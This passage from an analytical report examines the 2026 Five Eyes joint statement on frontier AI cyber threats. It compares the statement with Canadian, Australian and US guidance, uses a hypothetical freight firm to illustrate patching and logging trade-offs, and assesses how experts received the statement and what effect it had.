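All five practical actions appear somewhere in the April documents. The appeal to leaders also had a recent precedent, as New Zealand's NCSC had given them a list of questions to put to their security teams. Some of these questions were better than anything in the statement. For example, leaders could ask for the results of the last tabletop exercise, which a manager can't answer with a simple yes. They could also ask how the organisation would cope if it had to patch more often, which the freight firm's board needs to know.

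The UK NCSC had also asked more of software makers. Computer Weekly reports that the agency's May post again urged technology firms to use memory-safe designs and containment, which limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw.

The statement's main addition was its forecast that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months. ASD's second notice had come closest, warning that hostile actors might no longer be many months behind. But ASD cited test results from AISI and the 271 flaws in Firefox, while the six agency heads cited no evidence for their forecast.

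### What the signatories ask for elsewhere

Two days after the joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published its own statement for Canadian organisations. It repeats most of the joint advice and adds or sharpens six requests.

| Canadian request | What it could mean for the freight firm |
|---|---|
| Central logs | Copy records from the gateway, laptops and booking system to one place |
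| Segmentation | Block the laptops from the database server |
| Phishing-resistant login | Give each dispatcher a security key |
| Checks on service providers | Ask the company that hosts the website how quickly it patches |
| Rules for staff use of AI | Tell dispatchers not to paste customers' contracts into a public chatbot |
| Incident reporting | Tell the national agency about a suspected break-in as soon as possible |

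The joint statement covers logins and isolation in more general terms but does not address central logs, service providers, staff use of AI or reporting.

Central logs are probably the most serious omission. An intruder who controls the gateway can delete the records on it, but can't so easily delete copies already sent elsewhere. Central storage also makes it easier to connect events on different machines. The six agencies want defenders to use AI to monitor unusual behaviour, and an AI tool can't do that without such records.

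Reporting an incident can protect other organisations. If the freight firm explains how the intruder got through its gateway, the national agency can warn everyone else who owns the same model of gateway. In the 2026 statement, the agencies stress how much threat information they share with each other, but they don't ask organisations to contribute any. The 2024 fact sheet from CISA and its partners told leaders to report incidents immediately and listed contact details for all five countries.

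The statement also leaves out other useful advice from 2024. CISA and its partners suggested that smaller organisations without a security team pay an outside company to do the work, which would suit a freight firm with one IT manager. They also told operators to test running their equipment manually. A water company, for example, would check that its engineers can still work the pumps by hand if the controller fails.

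The six agencies may have wanted a short text that five countries could agree on, and left the details to national bodies. But the Canadian statement is about as long, so they probably had room for a few more requests.

The Cyber Centre also disclosed that it takes part in Project Glasswing. This makes it more likely that the signatories based their forecast on direct knowledge of models like Mythos Preview.

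### Australia's guidance of 6 July

The most practical follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), came two weeks after the statement. It is for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises, and lists 19 actions grouped as immediate, short-term, medium-term and long-term. Most concern internet-facing services such as websites, where attackers can use AI to target many victims at once.

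The immediate group appears to consist of the first six actions:

- Name an executive who is accountable for the risks from attackers' use of AI and from the organisation's own use of it.
- Have the board or executive committee accept more short outages of internet-facing services, including outages from bad patches.
- Rapidly patch or mitigate flaws of every severity in those services, automatically if a bad patch is unlikely to do much harm or is easy to undo.
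- Have the board or executive committee accept less risk from unsupported internet-facing services, and replace them much more urgently.
- Identify every internet-facing service daily, remove the unnecessary ones, and watch the unsupported ones more closely until they are gone.
- Provide enough people and resources for all of this.

The Five Eyes agencies told leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs" without naming any. ASD names one, saying boards should accept more downtime in return for less exposure to attack.

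For the freight firm, weekly patching at two hours a time would take the upload page down for 104 hours a year. If one patch in 50 also causes a 20-hour outage, the total rises to about 125 hours, compared with about ten for quarterly patching. A board might reasonably accept that, or pay for a second server so that customers can keep uploading forms during patching. If the board never discusses the question, the IT manager will probably be blamed for the first bad patch and go back to patching once a quarter.

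The daily check that ASD asks for would reveal a forgotten warehouse camera within a day of someone putting it online. CISA requires federal agencies to confirm their exposed internet addresses only once a quarter, although it also scans those agencies' systems itself.

ASD also moved closer to CISA on which patches to install first. In April it had suggested that organisations consider applying every patch, regardless of severity. In July it limited the most urgent patching to internet-facing services and left other devices to a later risk assessment, so the flaw in the route-planning program on the dispatchers' laptops would no longer be among the first to fix. The agencies still differ on exposed flaws that meet none of CISA's other criteria. CISA allows 60 days to fix these, while ASD wants organisations to deal with them rapidly.

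The next six actions, which are probably the short-term ones, are mostly about limiting and detecting a break-in. They include separating internet-facing services from one another and from the office network, collecting logs centrally, and checking that controls work. ASD also wants organisations to test whether they can quickly block network traffic and reset every user's password.

A mass password reset is harder to carry out than to order. If the freight firm resets 40 passwords late on a Friday, staff at home need some way other than email to prove who they are before they get new ones. It is better for the firm to discover this in a test than during an attack.

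The medium-term actions include using AI to check code and analyse logs, and choosing better suppliers. ASD recommends software whose makers release security patches separately from optional new features. If the maker of the upload software puts a security fix and a redesigned page in the same update, and the firm installs it automatically, the new page may confuse customers or stop working with the booking system. Separate releases would let the firm install the fix automatically and test the redesign later.

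The only long-term action is to move to a network design in which no user or system gets trust by default.

ASD still doesn't define "rapidly", and the closest it comes to a deadline is asking organisations to identify exposed services daily. But an auditor could check much of its list, such as whether an organisation has named an executive and whether it can produce yesterday's record of exposed services. The joint statement's request to accelerate patching is harder to check, because a firm that cut its patching time from 90 days to 89 could say it had complied.

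The statement deserves credit for the July guidance only if it helped bring that guidance about. The Australian Signals Directorate had already promised "a range of upcoming guidance" in its notice of 30 April, so it probably would have published something similar without the statement.

### How experts received the statement

Cybersecurity Dive observed that the recommendations mirrored what experts had been saying for decades. In July, writing about frontier AI in general, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer told clients that they shouldn't have needed it to make them review their security. The firm advised them to act urgently but without panic, and added that most attackers were still using traditional techniques such as stolen passwords.

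Security companies mostly supported the statement, though they had a commercial interest in doing so. Tarre (2026), in *Five Eyes AI cyber warning prompts calls for faster defence*, quoted Martyn Beal of TrendAI, who called the advice "refreshingly practical". Gary Barlet of Illumio agreed with the warning but thought too many organisations still hoped to solve the problem by patching. He said they had been unable to keep up even before AI and still wouldn't be able to.

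Beal also said that AI was cutting the time between vulnerability and exploitation "from years to months". The agencies had used their phrase about years and months to describe how soon AI would transform cyber capabilities. Since a specialist who admired the statement misread its central claim, many executives probably did too.

Complaints that the advice was too general were less direct. Tarre reported that vendors expected governments to issue more prescriptive guidance. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* that Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point agreed with the agencies about the threat but called for an international coalition to produce a best-practice guide. His request suggests that he did not consider the statement to be such a guide.

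The statement is vague partly because of its audience. No single patching deadline would suit both a bank and a car factory, and a board doesn't need firewall settings. But New Zealand's questions for leaders are short and suit any organisation, yet they are still hard to answer with an empty assurance.

### The case for repeating old advice

The best reason to repeat the advice is that many organisations haven't followed it, as Verizon's patching figures show. Some government agencies haven't either. iTnews reports that Australian government bodies must meet a set level of ASD's Essential Eight, a list of basic security measures, for patching and for hardening applications. But the national auditor has found agencies falling short.

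The auditor's findings also weaken the case for the statement. If government bodies neglect compulsory basic measures, another voluntary request seems unlikely to change much. Repetition helps people who didn't know what to do or didn't think it mattered, but it does little for an IT manager who knows the gateway is out of support and has no money to replace it.

That IT manager might still benefit if the message reaches the person who controls the budget. The security firm IOActive's *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026) calls the statement an unusually unified expression of urgency. A three-page document signed by six agency heads is easier to show a board than a technical notice, and directors may take it more seriously than a request from their own staff.

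ABA Banking Journal's *‘Five Eyes’ nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026) passed the warning on to American bankers two days after the statement. But many executives in Australia and the UK had already heard similar warnings. On 22 May, AICD's *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told company directors that "industry and boards must act now". British ministers had written to business leaders in April, and in May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to be ready to recover quickly and to consider AI-enabled defences.

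The joint statement may have added more in the United States, where CISA had written its June directive for federal agencies rather than company boards. It could also help multinational companies, whose security chiefs can show the same document to directors in several countries.

### What had changed by December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the statement had changed any organisation's security budget or patching speed. Tarre wrote in June that vendors were seeing more demand for tools that help boards decide which risks matter most. However, the vendors gave no figures, and the article appeared only eight days after the statement.

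The clearest trace of the statement is in Australian financial regulation, where APRA and ASIC listed it as a resource in their August paper. The paper came out of roundtables with more than 380 organisations and 600 attendees, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. The regulators were making a serious effort to change how firms behave, but the statement doesn't seem to have started it. In the paper's press release, ASIC (2026) gave as background APRA's call to industry of 30 April and its own of 8 May, both before the June statement.

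Australia's Council of Financial Regulators also told financial institutions to patch faster, reduce their attack surfaces and plan back-up payment arrangements. Capital Brief reported this alongside the Five Eyes warning on the day the warning reached Australia. The council is very unlikely to have drafted its message in response within hours, but officials may have coordinated the two.

In August, AICD repeated the statement's main themes to company directors, telling them that cyber security was "a core business risk that requires leadership at the board level". The wording is very close to the statement's, but the agencies had used the same phrase in 2024, so it's unclear which document AICD was following.

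Some advisers seem to have relied on earlier documents instead of the Five Eyes statement. The July briefing from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions advisories from ASD, APRA and ASIC, but not the statement. Its closing checklist tells organisations to validate core controls, minimise attack surfaces, patch promptly and build layered defences that assume breach. These items follow ASD's 30 April notice almost word for word. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's bank regulator OSFI, likewise referred institutions to the Cyber Centre's April advisory.

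CISA's directive had a much more visible effect. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for government use, responded within six days by announcing that its new rules for detecting, fixing and reporting vulnerabilities would become mandatory by 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026). A binding order naturally gets a faster response than an appeal, but the directive was also more specific. FedRAMP could match its rules to CISA's four questions, whereas the joint statement has no figure or test that a regulator could copy.

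The Five Eyes agencies appear to have issued no further joint guidance on frontier AI by early December either, but they continued to work on the subject separately. New Zealand's NCSC said it would keep publishing advice and would help government bodies consider security when they buy and build digital systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that its advice on frontier AI "remains largely unchanged" and promised practical guides to AI harnesses like the one Mozilla built for Firefox.

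Better evidence may come in 2027, when new surveys and breach reports should cover the months after the statement. Even if they show that firms are patching faster, it will be hard to attribute the change to the statement. The same boards heard from ministers, regulators and Anthropic within a few months, and their IT staff had a more immediate reason to hurry. Microsoft's June 2026 release contained 206 vulnerability patches, the most it had ever issued at once, according to ASD. To separate these influences, researchers would have to ask boards what they changed and why.
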